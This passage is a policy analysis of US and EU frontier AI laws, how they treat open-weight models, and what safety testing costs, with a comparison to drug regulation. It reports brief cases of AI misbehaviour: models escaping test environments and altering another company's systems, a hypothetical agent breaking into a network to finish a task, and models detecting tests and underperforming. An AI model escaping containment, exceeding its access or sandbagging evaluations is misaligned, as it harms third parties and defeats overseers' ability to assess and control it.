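where a token is a word or a piece of one. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an open model with 405 billion parameters that read 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the EU threshold but less than half the US one.

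DeepSeek-V3, from the same year, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. This design is called a mixture of experts, and most of the big Chinese open models use it. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Its main training run therefore took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold, although the model is larger than Meta's.

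A newer model of this type that used 50 billion parameters per token would cross the EU threshold after training on about 33 trillion tokens, which is a realistic amount. It would cross the US threshold only after 333 trillion. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model is rewarded for succeeding at tasks, adds to the total and is included under SB 53. A developer can also save compute by distillation, which is training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A fixed compute threshold therefore favours efficient followers, many of which publish their weights, over the companies that spend the most on compute.

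The main duties in the state laws apply only if a developer and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Roll Call reports the same figure for large developers in the June federal draft. Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Alibaba all earn far more than that, so any of them would face the full set of duties if it trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not it published the weights. AI2 and university groups are far below both the revenue and compute thresholds.

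A specialist laboratory that gives its models away might cross the compute threshold but not the revenue one. It would still have to publish a shorter report on the model and tell California about serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework. The June federal draft went further and exempted every developer with revenue below $50 million.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act added a spending threshold, which would matter for a well-funded laboratory with few customers. It also let the regulator raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Raising them could keep developers behind the frontier exempt.

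These rules therefore mostly don't cover the developers mentioned most often in complaints, such as universities, non-profits and young start-ups. This is strong evidence against the claim that existing US law burdens small open developers, but weaker evidence about the large publishers. The thresholds are also of limited use against the strongest Chinese models, because their developers might fall below 10²⁶ operations, earn too little or be hard for a US state to enforce its law against.

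### Where the EU's exemption ends

The EU's AI Act gives suppliers of general-purpose models four basic duties. They must keep technical documents for the regulator, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the technical documents and the information for other companies. If a model's weights and description are public, people who want to build on it can consult them directly. Suppliers of these models must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training data summary.

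Many open-weight models do not qualify for the exemption, which requires a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 rule out licences that allow only research or cap the number of users. Meta's Llama 3 licence fails because it requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission. A developer that charges for access to the model also loses the exemption.

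The exemption ends completely when a model poses "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes this risk above 10²⁵ training operations. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate smaller models. Article 55 then requires developers of open and closed models alike to evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against attack.

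The EU spares weaker open models some paperwork but gives the strongest ones no relief. This is nearly the opposite of subsidizing the closed labs' rivals, because the exempt models are not the ones that hold down the closed labs' prices.

Developers can show compliance with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. CSIS notes that the Act itself does not require outside evaluators. The Code does, except when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a qualified evaluator. Under the Code, developers should also let independent researchers study their models after release, and offering a public download is one way to do so. Open-weight developers therefore meet this request automatically, while closed developers have to arrange access.

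The penalties are less favourable to small companies. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €1.8 billion for a company with a turnover of €60 billion, or 3%, and €15 million for one with a turnover of €20 million, or 75%. Regulators must set fines in proportion to the offence, so a small developer would be unlikely to pay the maximum, but its lawyers would still have to advise it on the risk.

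### What a developer can still do after release

Slater argues that duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls. Before release, open and closed developers have the same control. Both can test a model, delay it, write a framework, admit an auditor and protect employees who report problems. Testing open weights properly takes extra work but is feasible.

After a model is released, only a developer that keeps the weights private can monitor every user. If a law required developers to monitor all use of their models, open-weight developers could comply only by withholding the weights.

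The laws mostly require developers to report incidents they have discovered. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger, and New York and Illinois allow 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. This duty is lighter for open developers because they see less of what happens with their models and so discover fewer incidents. The public learns less as a result, although members of the public can file reports themselves.

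Open-weight models are harder to fix after release because the developer cannot update other people's copies. The June federal draft would have let auditors issue a new report if later discoveries cast doubt on an earlier finding that a developer was managing its risks. A closed developer could respond to a bad report by restricting its model. An open-weight developer could not restrict copies already downloaded, so it would have to be more cautious from the start, withholding or weakening models that later evidence might show to be dangerous. That could be a greater burden than the tests.

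Nearly all of the rules that CSIS compared also require developers to secure their weights against theft. Read literally, such a duty could seem to forbid publishing them. In SB 53, the duty applies only to "unreleased" weights, so an open developer has to protect its weights only until it releases them.

The European Commission can also order a developer to recall a dangerous model, and the SAFE AI Act would let the US government issue emergency halting orders. No order can recall the copies that people have saved, but it could apply to the companies that host the model. Most users of the largest open models depend on these companies and would lose access if Amazon, Microsoft and the specialist hosts dropped the model, though a well-equipped foreign government that had saved the weights could still run it.

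Some other technology laws exempt open-source software or regulate it more lightly. After objections to California's age-checking law for operating systems, legislators excluded anyone who distributes software under a licence that lets people "copy, redistribute, and modify" it. Colorado adopted a similar exclusion. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act exempts most free software supplied outside commercial activity, and sets lighter duties for "open-source software stewards", the organisations that look after open-source projects.

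These exclusions would be a poor fit for frontier AI, because a model that helped someone make a pathogen could do far more harm than a volunteer-run version of Linux that fails to ask for a user's age. Slater does not want a general exemption for open development either.

A more suitable rule would keep the duties that a developer can perform before release and drop those that require it to observe its users. Legislators could ask hosts, which have customers and records, to watch for misuse. This would match each party's duties to what it controls, but it would impose the recurring costs that most help closed laboratories.

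### Answering for other people's versions

Anyone can change an open model, so lawmakers have to decide who is responsible for the result. SB 1047, the most controversial attempt, required developers to be able to shut down their models and any derivatives completely. Developers of open models could not have done this for every copy, and legislators limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control. They also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as the developer of a new one if that person spent more than $10 million and used enough compute. CSIS found no shutdown requirement in the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

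Under SB 53, a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. Someone who downloads a giant model and fine-tunes it on an ordinary budget does not take on the original developer's duties. The European Commission's guidelines suggest that a company that modifies a model should count as a supplier if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Its duties then cover only its own changes. AI2's Tulu 3, which is built on Meta's Llama, used far less compute than that.

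These rules are lenient toward people who build on open weights. The original publisher must still consider before release what others might do with the model, but it does not have to write a new report each time someone else changes it.

Liability could undo this. According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Trahan has separately proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

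A small business could download an open model, fine-tune it to manage its computers and leave it running overnight, and the model could break into another company's network to finish a task. Nobody would have intended this, so it seems to be the kind of harm the SAFE AI Act is meant to cover. If the model were closed, its developer could check the records, and its contract with the business could settle who pays. The publisher of an open model probably has no records and may never have heard of the business. It also cannot know how many copies are running, so an insurer would struggle to price its coverage.

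A court would have to decide whether the dangerous behaviour was already present in the published weights or came from the fine-tuning. Because the original weights are public, experts for both sides can run them in the same situation and see whether the behaviour appears. A law could use this test to make the publisher liable for behaviour that appears in the original model and the business liable for behaviour its own changes introduced.

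The reach of the SAFE AI Act's liability rule also depends on the word "unintended". If a terrorist asks a model for help with a weapon, the model is doing what its user intends, so the rule as Hashim and colleagues describe it would not obviously apply. Excluding such misuse would spare publishers the liability they have most reason to fear, since deliberate misuse by strangers is the risk they can do least about. A wider rule that made developers pay for every harmful use, however the user had altered the model, could make publishing a powerful model uninsurable. A closed laboratory would face the same rule but could do far more to limit its losses.

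### A federal review that leaves out open weights

The federal government's testing programme currently treats open models more leniently than closed ones. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model, which could find thousands of software weaknesses without human help. The White House then considered requiring a government review before release. According to CSIS, the June 2026 executive order instead created a voluntary arrangement in which companies give the government early access. CAISI agreed to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, in addition to those from Anthropic and OpenAI.

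The detailed framework followed in August. Since the White House has not published it, the evidence that it leaves out open weights comes from press reports.

Participation may be less voluntary than it sounds. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that any company that refuses to cooperate faces the threat of export controls or some other intervention. The government had already used export controls on 12 June, when it issued a directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Hashim and colleagues likewise write that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalise the administration's current approach.

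MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion of open weights partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a new lobby group. Some officials had separately suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models, in retaliation for alleged distillation from US ones, and the campaign opposed those measures. If he is right, the companies that have most visibly shaped a US testing rule to suit their business are ones that support open models.

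MacCarthy opposes a ban on open models but wants them included in the review. His best example is Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1, which got onto the internet during a cybersecurity test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. He argues that it would be absurd to exempt that version from testing because Meta had decided to release the weights. He adds that the open model Kimi K3 also escaped from its test environment, though it didn't break into anyone else's system. This is a convincing argument for testing before release, because a model's tendency to misbehave by accident does not depend on who holds the weights.

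MacCarthy is less convincing when he answers critics who say that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them, in some cases within minutes. He replies that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning or distillation. But the developer of a closed model can monitor customers' fine-tuning and stop it, and a distilled copy is usually less capable than the original. It would be better to concede that an open model's safeguards may not last and test the model without them.

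It is hard to deal with an open model that fails a safety test, because its weights are easy to copy. MacCarthy thinks a ban could still work, because most people get the weights from sites such as Hugging Face or use the models through large cloud companies, and US law can reach both. A ban would push a dangerous model onto the dark web, where ordinary companies would not want it. He admits that foreign servers would remain out of reach without international cooperation, especially with China.

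This is probably a realistic account of what a ban would achieve, and it should trouble both sides. Closed laboratories compete for the business of ordinary companies, but the danger comes from criminals and hostile governments, who are the most likely to keep a copy of a banned model. A ban after publication could therefore remove most of the commercial competition from an open model but only part of the risk. A review before publication has a better chance of removing more of the risk and less of the competition, because it can stop a dangerous model before anyone has the weights and let a harmless one compete.

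It can do so only if the developer submits the model. MacCarthy suggests making compliance a condition of selling any model, foreign or domestic, to US customers. He thinks exempting open models gives up leverage, because Chinese laboratories can then reach the US market without accepting any tests.

Hashim and colleagues report that by early December, the White House's SI Force had also told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. The short deadline favours companies such as Anthropic, which had already committed to outside evaluators.

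## What testing costs and who pays

Nobody appears to have published the full cost of a frontier model's safety assessment, but figures for several parts suggest that a first assessment costs between several hundred thousand and a few million dollars, on top of the developer's own staff. That is a negligible expense for a leading laboratory but more than most university groups could pay. Waiting for an assessment may cost more than the assessment itself, though there is much less data on the cost of delay.

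### Running a test is cheap, but building one is not

In an automated test, a model works through a set of tasks and the evaluator pays for the computing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, publishes some of its costs for cyber ranges, the simulated networks that models try to break into. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. At advertised prices, ten runs of a model on one range would cost about $12 to $850.

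AISI's hardest cyber range, Zero Energy, imitates a well-defended company network. It took five months to design, build and secure, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra then broke into it in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168 per run. Twelve runs at that price cost about $2,000, or a few days of one engineer's pay.

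Evaluators have to replace tests as models outgrow them, and the replacements tend to cost more. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, says that a harder version of one popular cyber test would need serious software flaws that nobody has published. One such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

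Tests made up of long, many-step tasks also use more computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) puts the cost of running nine models through nine such tests at about $40,000, or roughly $4,400 per model. Results from a single attempt at each test are not very reliable, and eight attempts would cost about $36,000 per model. These tests measure general ability rather than danger, but safety tests of this kind use similar computing. Even a thorough set of automated safety tests would probably cost a developer well under $1 million to run.

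### Trials with people, and the staff to run them

Models now outperform experts on most of the written biology tests that developers once used to rule out danger. A more convincing method is to give people a model and see what they can do in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They attempted five tasks over eight weeks. Some participants could use only the internet, while others could also use leading AI models.

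This trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), a non-profit evaluation group. METR compares it with two written biology tests, which cost $2.9 million and about $0.4 million to develop. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* puts the usual cost of developing a test lower, at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Most of a trial's cost is fixed, and adding another model is easy once the organisers have recruited the participants. Ten developers sharing a trial like this one would pay $190,000 each. The next trials may cost more, because METR wants to know whether AI helps teams of experts, not only novices, and experts are harder to recruit. No one has yet published a cost figure for such a trial.

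Developers do not seem to publish what they spend on their own testing staff either. The nearest substitute is a rough guess at the budgets of two evaluation groups, reproduced on the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Apollo Research* page: $5 million a year for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research. Both groups examine many models and also do research, so one assessment should cost much less than either budget.

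### Auditors and paperwork

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the best estimates of what outside evaluations cost, though they are loose. A basic audit, equal to the best current practice, would cost about $300,000 to $600,000. A deeper audit, which the paper recommends for the companies closest to the frontier, would cost $1 million or more. Audits at two higher levels would cost several million dollars a year, but auditors do not yet know how to do them.

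These audits examine the company as well as its models. A company with one model still needs someone to review its security and decision-making, so it may pay almost as much as a company with ten.

The most specific estimate for legal work and documentation is by Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. For *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) used several language models to read a draft of the RAISE Act and estimate the work involved. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. At an assumed $150 an hour, the first year would cost about $160,000 to $420,000.

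These estimates are weak evidence because they are guesses by language models and vary widely. The draft law also required regular outside audits, which the final law does not require, so the real cost is probably lower. But neither New York nor California seems to have published an official estimate of what its frontier law costs a developer.

A testing law affects competition through the costs it adds to what a company already does. Rinehart quotes the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who wrote that it would "not require many changes" from most AI companies' existing practice. If he is right, the leading laboratories would pay very little extra, while a newcomer without a safety team would pay the full cost of complying.

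Estimates for the EU's AI Act are often much higher. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats estimates that the Act could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and add up to 17% to development costs. Both figures come from a dispute over the Commission's 2021 proposal, which regulated high-risk uses such as recruitment software and did not yet include duties for general-purpose models. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, calculated the €400,000 for a small business selling one high-risk system. Researchers behind the Commission's cost study replied that the highest figures assumed a company starting with no quality controls. Neither side estimated the cost of testing a frontier model, so the figures are of little use here.

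### Which costs openness adds and which it removes

| Cost | Best published figure | When it recurs | Effect of publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building tests | Tens of thousands of dollars to $2.9 million for a biology test | When models outgrow the test | None |
| Running automated tests | About $1 to $429 per cyber-range run | With each version | Extra runs on hostile modifications |
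| Trial with human volunteers | $1.9 million | Perhaps once a year | May have to finish before release |
| Specialist staff | None for a single assessment | Continuously | Extra work on hostile modifications |
| Outside audit | $300,000 to over $1 million | Regularly, and after major changes | No monitoring system to inspect |
| Framework and reports | 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year | 280 to 1,600 hours a year | Little |
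| Monitoring and filters | None | For as long as the model is on sale | Developer avoids most of it |
| Delay | None | With each delayed release | Probably longer |

Building tests, running human trials and hiring auditors become more expensive as models become more capable, because easy tests can no longer rule out dangerous capabilities. Running the finished tests costs much less but has to be repeated for every version.

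The main extra cost of an open release is testing the model after modifying it as an attacker would, and no developer appears to have published what that costs. Repeating the automated tests might add tens of thousands of dollars, and hiring specialists who can make a model better at hacking or biology would probably cost more.

Closed laboratories do some of this work too. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, and the biology trial used closed models without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. But an open-weight developer also has to anticipate, before release, how outsiders will improve its model. METR points out that outsiders may need months to build tools that make a model more useful. A closed laboratory can test its model again once those tools exist and restrict it if necessary.

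An open-weight developer doesn't have to run a monitoring service. METR believes that recent filters for biological and similar dangers probably took teams of software engineers months to develop, and someone has to run them for as long as the model is on sale. Over a model's lifetime, a closed laboratory could easily spend more on safety than an open-weight developer, even if the open-weight developer pays more for tests before release.

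Open weights also make outside checks easier. Axios reports that evaluators of closed models often share one connection with a usage limit, so they reach the limit before finishing a large test. Evaluators who download an open model have no such limit, and their tests cost its developer nothing.

Developers behind the frontier have another advantage, because the price of running a model at a given level of ability falls between ninefold and 900-fold a year after a leading model reaches that level, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber ability, so their developers could often use tests that others had already built. But they can do so only if those tests are available, and *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that 68% of the 519 evaluations cited in the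 safety documents for 75 models were internal.

### Two assumed bills

Suppose that testing one model costs either $2 million or $20 million. The lower figure would pay for a basic audit, paperwork, automated tests and a few specialists. The higher figure is a lot to spend on one model, since it equals the estimated yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research combined.

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to its securities filing. The smaller testing bill is 0.01% of that revenue and the larger is 0.12%. The table compares a laboratory of this size with a firm at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws and with two start-ups earning $40 million a year.

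| Assumed developer | Yearly revenue | $2 million bill | $20 million bill | Training budget | $2 million bill | $20 million bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $68 billion | 0.003% | 0.03% | $1 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| Firm at the revenue threshold | $500 million | 0.4% | 4% | $80 million | 2.5% | 25% |
| Start-up with a large training run | $40 million | 5% | 50% | $80 million | 2.5% | 25% |
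| Start-up with a cheap training run | $40 million | 5% | 50% | $6 million | 33% | 333% |

The training budgets are also assumptions, but they have some basis. *SB 53 FAQs* reports expert estimates that a training run at the legal compute threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) records Dario Amodei's prediction that frontier models trained in 2024 would cost about $1 billion and the next generation $10 billion. DeepSeek reported spending less than $6 million on DeepSeek-V3.

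As a share of revenue, testing costs either start-up 1,700 times as much as it costs the leading laboratory. As a share of training budget, it costs the start-up with the large training run only 12.5 times as much as the leading laboratory, and exactly as much as a firm with more than 12 times the start-up's revenue. Investors who put up $80 million to train a model can probably provide another $2 million to test it.

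The start-up with the cheap training run looks worse off by this measure. The smaller testing bill adds a third to the cost of its model, and the larger is more than three times the cost of training. For a group that spends $100,000 fine-tuning someone else's weights, even the smaller bill is 20 times the cost of the project. Developers who make models cheaply therefore have the most reason to fear a fixed testing bill, whatever their revenue.

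Training budget is a better predictor than revenue of whether a developer will go ahead with a model, because start-ups and non-profits often rely on investment or donations. A $2 million testing bill would be unlikely to stop Alibaba, Nvidia or even a well-funded specialist laboratory from publishing weights. A $20 million bill might make a specialist laboratory publish fewer models. The smallest developers could not pay either bill, but their models do little to hold down the prices of closed laboratories.

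The table is also based on one assessment a year. A developer that publishes a model in a dozen sizes would pay 12 times as much, unless the regulator let it test them all together.

### The price of waiting

There seems to be no published estimate of the cost of delaying a frontier release, so this example also relies on assumptions. If a new model would raise revenue by 5%, a laboratory earning $17 billion a quarter would lose about $280 million for each month of delay, or 14 times the larger test bill. A start-up earning $40 million a year would lose about $170,000 a month from the same 5%, but it might depend on the new model for most of its business. If the model would have doubled its revenue, the start-up would lose $3.3 million a month.

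A developer that gives its model away has no sales to lose, but the model becomes less attractive as others improve. If open models had to wait three months longer than closed ones, the gap AISI measured between them would grow from 4–7 months to 7–10 months. Closed laboratories could then charge high prices for longer, even if the government paid for every test.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues instead that countries gain little by giving up safety rules for speed, because technical leads disappear within months and well-designed rules can help companies work more smoothly. This is a good argument about national strategy, but a one-month delay is serious for a company that expects its lead to last only five months.

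Human trials cause the worst timing problem. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four frontier models came out while the biology trial was running. METR therefore suggests holding trials about twice a year and relying on quicker tests in between. If a trial showed that a model was dangerous, the developer could then strengthen the safeguards.

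METR acknowledges that this works only for releases that a developer can reverse. An open-weight developer whose model is close to a dangerous level of ability would have to wait for the next trial, perhaps for months, or publish without the evidence. This may be the largest burden that openness itself adds, and a law that treated open and closed models alike would not remove it, because nobody can recall published weights.

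A shortage of evaluators could add delays. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement until 2030 so that the young auditing industry could grow. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the White House's December deadline for hiring auditors applies to Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Their pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits, but these companies may take up most of the auditors' time. If a later law required smaller developers to hire auditors too, they could face higher prices and longer waits.

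### Ways to share or lower the bill

The simplest way to relieve small developers is for the government to do the testing, as CAISI and AISI already do for some models. A developer would then pay for little more than its own staff's time. But taxpayers would pay for tests that Anthropic or Google could easily afford, unless the government charged fees based on revenue. A public agency also has limited capacity. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results only for OpenAI's models, though AISI says in it that it expects to test other laboratories' models in the future. An open-weight developer that needed a government test before release could wait a long time.

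Donors and industry funds already pay for some outside testing. METR is funded by donations, although AI companies give it free access to their models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by large AI companies, has joined the non-profit Sentinel Bio in funding a large laboratory study, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*. Pooled funding suits trials because their costs are mostly fixed. But funders can influence what evaluators study. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found that a few funders supply most of the money for outside evaluators, and that some evaluators receive money from the developers whose models they test. If a fund run by closed laboratories also decided which tests an open model must pass, those laboratories would have the influence over competitors that critics fear.

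Sharing tests would stop everyone from paying for the same work. According to Hugging Face, a laboratory, a university group and an auditor may each pay to run the same test on the same model, because none of them publishes detailed results that the others could use. AISI has released a free tool, optstop, that ends a test once the results are precise enough. However, a public test loses value when developers train their models on the answers. SecureBio says the most realistic biology tests may also be too dangerous to publish. Keeping those tests with a trusted organisation would solve both problems, but every developer would then depend on that organisation for access.

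A regulator could also start with cheap screening tests and require expensive tests only for models that score well on them. For simple question-and-answer tests, Hugging Face reports that researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked models in nearly the same order. For many-step tasks, the largest reduction is only about 3.5-fold. Screening would help most small developers, because a model that clearly lacks dangerous knowledge would not need a $1.9 million trial.

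Screening can miss a dangerous model if the evaluator fails to bring out its full ability or the model detects the test and underperforms. SecureBio stresses that wrongly clearing a dangerous model is far worse than over-testing a harmless one. For open weights, evaluators would also have to screen a fine-tuned copy, since fine-tuning might supply knowledge the original lacks. California's failed SB 1047 originally let developers behind the frontier claim an exemption before they began training. *Thoughts on SB 1047* argues that removing this exemption probably made compliance notably more expensive without improving safety.

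Developers below a law's thresholds pay none of its testing costs. Legislators raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to a California Assembly analysis. According to *SB 53 FAQs*, only OpenAI and xAI were known to meet both the compute threshold and the lower revenue threshold, so the change mainly helps companies that reach the compute threshold later. However, a company whose revenue grows from $499 million to $501 million takes on all the main duties at once. A revenue threshold also exempts rich laboratories that sell nothing. An earlier version of New York's RAISE Act instead covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on training compute. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* notes that this would have included Ilya Sutskever's laboratory, Safe Superintelligence.

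Developers can get around spending thresholds by leaving costs out of their totals. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, point out that the $6 million figure for DeepSeek-V3 excludes the cost of training R1, a stronger model whose answers helped to train it. They would count everything spent on a project except work that only reduces risk. Without that exception, a developer just below the threshold could skip a safety test to avoid crossing it.

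For derivative models, the cheapest approach is to reuse the original model's test results. This would spare the group with the $100,000 project most of the expense, because somebody has already paid for most of the evidence. But Casper and colleagues warn that closely related models do not always behave alike, and that modest further training can substantially change what a capable model can do. Responsibility is also hard to assign. According to thezvi's *Guide to SB 1047*, the original developer stayed responsible for modifications costing less than $10 million, even when strangers made them. A fairer compromise would be to let the group reuse the original results and repeat only the cheap automated tests, with a full assessment if the scores for dangerous abilities rose sharply, although a group that wanted to cause harm would not report its scores.

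## Evidence from medicines and medical devices

No government has required safety tests of AI models for long enough to show how developers respond. The US has required safety reviews of new medicines since 1938 and has had similar rules for medical devices since 1976. Economists who studied both industries found that strict testing reduced the number of new products and probably hurt small firms most. But the damage in medicines seems to have come mainly from much longer waits for approval and from a requirement to prove that drugs work, which has no equivalent in AI safety tests.

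### What Congress added in 1962

Under the 1938 law, a company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe. If the FDA did not object within a fixed period, the company could start selling the drug.

The Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962 required companies to prove that a drug worked for the uses they claimed. Companies also had to submit a plan before testing a drug on people, and the FDA could change or stop the trial. The amendments gave the FDA control over advertising claims and removed the time limit after which a company could treat the agency's silence as approval.

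Starting in 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver held hearings on companies that charged high prices for new drugs of doubtful value. His proposals might have failed without the scandal over thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects in Europe. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the US market under the old law, although some doctors had received it for experiments. The scandal was about safety, but the main new requirement in the law it led to was about effectiveness.

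### Fewer new drugs

*An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) reports that companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new active ingredient per year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 per year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate what would have happened without the law, Peltzman used data from 1948 to 1962 to fit a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the number of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already developed. For the years after the law, the model predicted about 41 new drugs a year. The actual number was 25 a year lower, and Peltzman attributed the whole difference to the law.

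Patients would gain from a smaller flow of new drugs if the missing ones were mostly useless, but Peltzman found little sign of that. If advertising had fooled doctors into prescribing useless drugs, sales of new drugs should have dropped as the doctors learned better, but sales mostly held steady. Hospitals, whose expert committees should have been harder to fool, at first bought far fewer of the new drugs than other buyers, but they nearly caught up within four years.

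Peltzman estimated that patients lost $300 million to $400 million a year from the missing drugs and about $50 million from weaker price competition. They saved at most about $75 million by buying fewer ineffective drugs. The net loss was like a 5% to 10% tax on prescriptions.

The FDA had a much lower opinion of the old drugs. Expert panels reviewed about 3,400 formulations that the agency had approved for safety alone and found only 12% effective for all their uses, according to the FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*. A drug among the other 88% could still have worked for some of its uses. Peltzman's estimates also cover only drugs with new ingredients. He noted that the American Medical Association's guide was especially critical of combination products, which he left out of this comparison.

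Even for new ingredients, the guide cast doubt on 16 of the 80 drugs it evaluated from 1960–62 but only 9 of 94 from 1964–70. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 15, so Peltzman did not accept it as proof that the law had screened out bad drugs, though it is at least a hint that it did.

His argument also depends on doctors learning from experience. Many patients recover whatever they take, so a doctor can keep prescribing a useless drug for years. Steady sales are therefore weak evidence that a drug works.

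### Britain as a comparison

In his model, Peltzman attributed everything that changed after 1962 to the law. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) lists four other possible explanations. The decline might have affected only unimportant drugs. Researchers might have used up the easy discoveries of the 1950s. Thalidomide might have made companies and doctors more cautious even without the law. Advances in the science of testing might have led companies to run more expensive tests anyway.

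Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the law's effect from most of these causes. Britain had its own thalidomide disaster, and its companies faced the same scientific difficulties, but it did not require proof of effectiveness until 1971. For each country, they measured the number of new drugs that its industry discovered and introduced per million dollars of earlier research spending.

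| Period | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain between 1960–61 and 1966–70. Something other than the US law was clearly making drugs harder to develop, so Peltzman probably attributed too much to the law. But the US decline was twice as steep. Using several versions of this comparison, Grabowski and colleagues estimate that regulation multiplied the cost of each new drug by 1.8 to 2.3 over the first decade, which was more than a third of the total increase.

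Britain is an imperfect control. It introduced its own safety reviews in 1963, and British companies that wanted to sell in the United States had to meet the US rules. Both facts would make the estimate of the US law's effect too low. More worryingly, the British figures cover only two years before the US law, so one unusual year could distort the starting point. However, the explanation that regulation reduced productivity is more convincing because British productivity more than halved in the early 1970s, when Britain began to require proof of effectiveness, while US productivity fell by only a quarter.

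### Large companies gained sales

Grabowski and Vernon found in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that drug innovation became more concentrated in large multinational companies after 1962. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, estimated the law's effect on firms of different sizes, with size measured by research spending and Britain again as the control. Small US firms suffered "devastating reductions in research productivity". The largest firms' productivity fell only moderately, and the sales they gained from weaker competition apparently more than offset the decline.

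This is close to what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts when compliance has a large fixed cost. It is the best evidence from medicines that a testing rule can make the biggest companies richer, although it shares the weaknesses of the British comparison.

This evidence does not show that large companies wanted the law. Kefauver used his hearings to attack the drug industry, and Peltzman, who was critical of the amendments, found it difficult to explain them as a disguised cartel. A neutral regulator can also end up favouring large firms, because officials may decide faster about companies whose earlier work they know.

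Small drug companies have survived partly by leaving the last stage of development to large ones. A typical start-up finds a promising compound, runs the first trials and then sells or licenses it to a large company, which pays for the biggest trials, applies for approval and sells the drug. *No Contest: Small Pharma Innovates Better Than Big Pharma*, from the think tank FREOPP, describes the industry's growing reliance on such companies for new drugs. A count of inventions would therefore suggest that small firms are flourishing under strict testing, even though many never compete with large companies for customers.

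### Devices that moved to a lighter class

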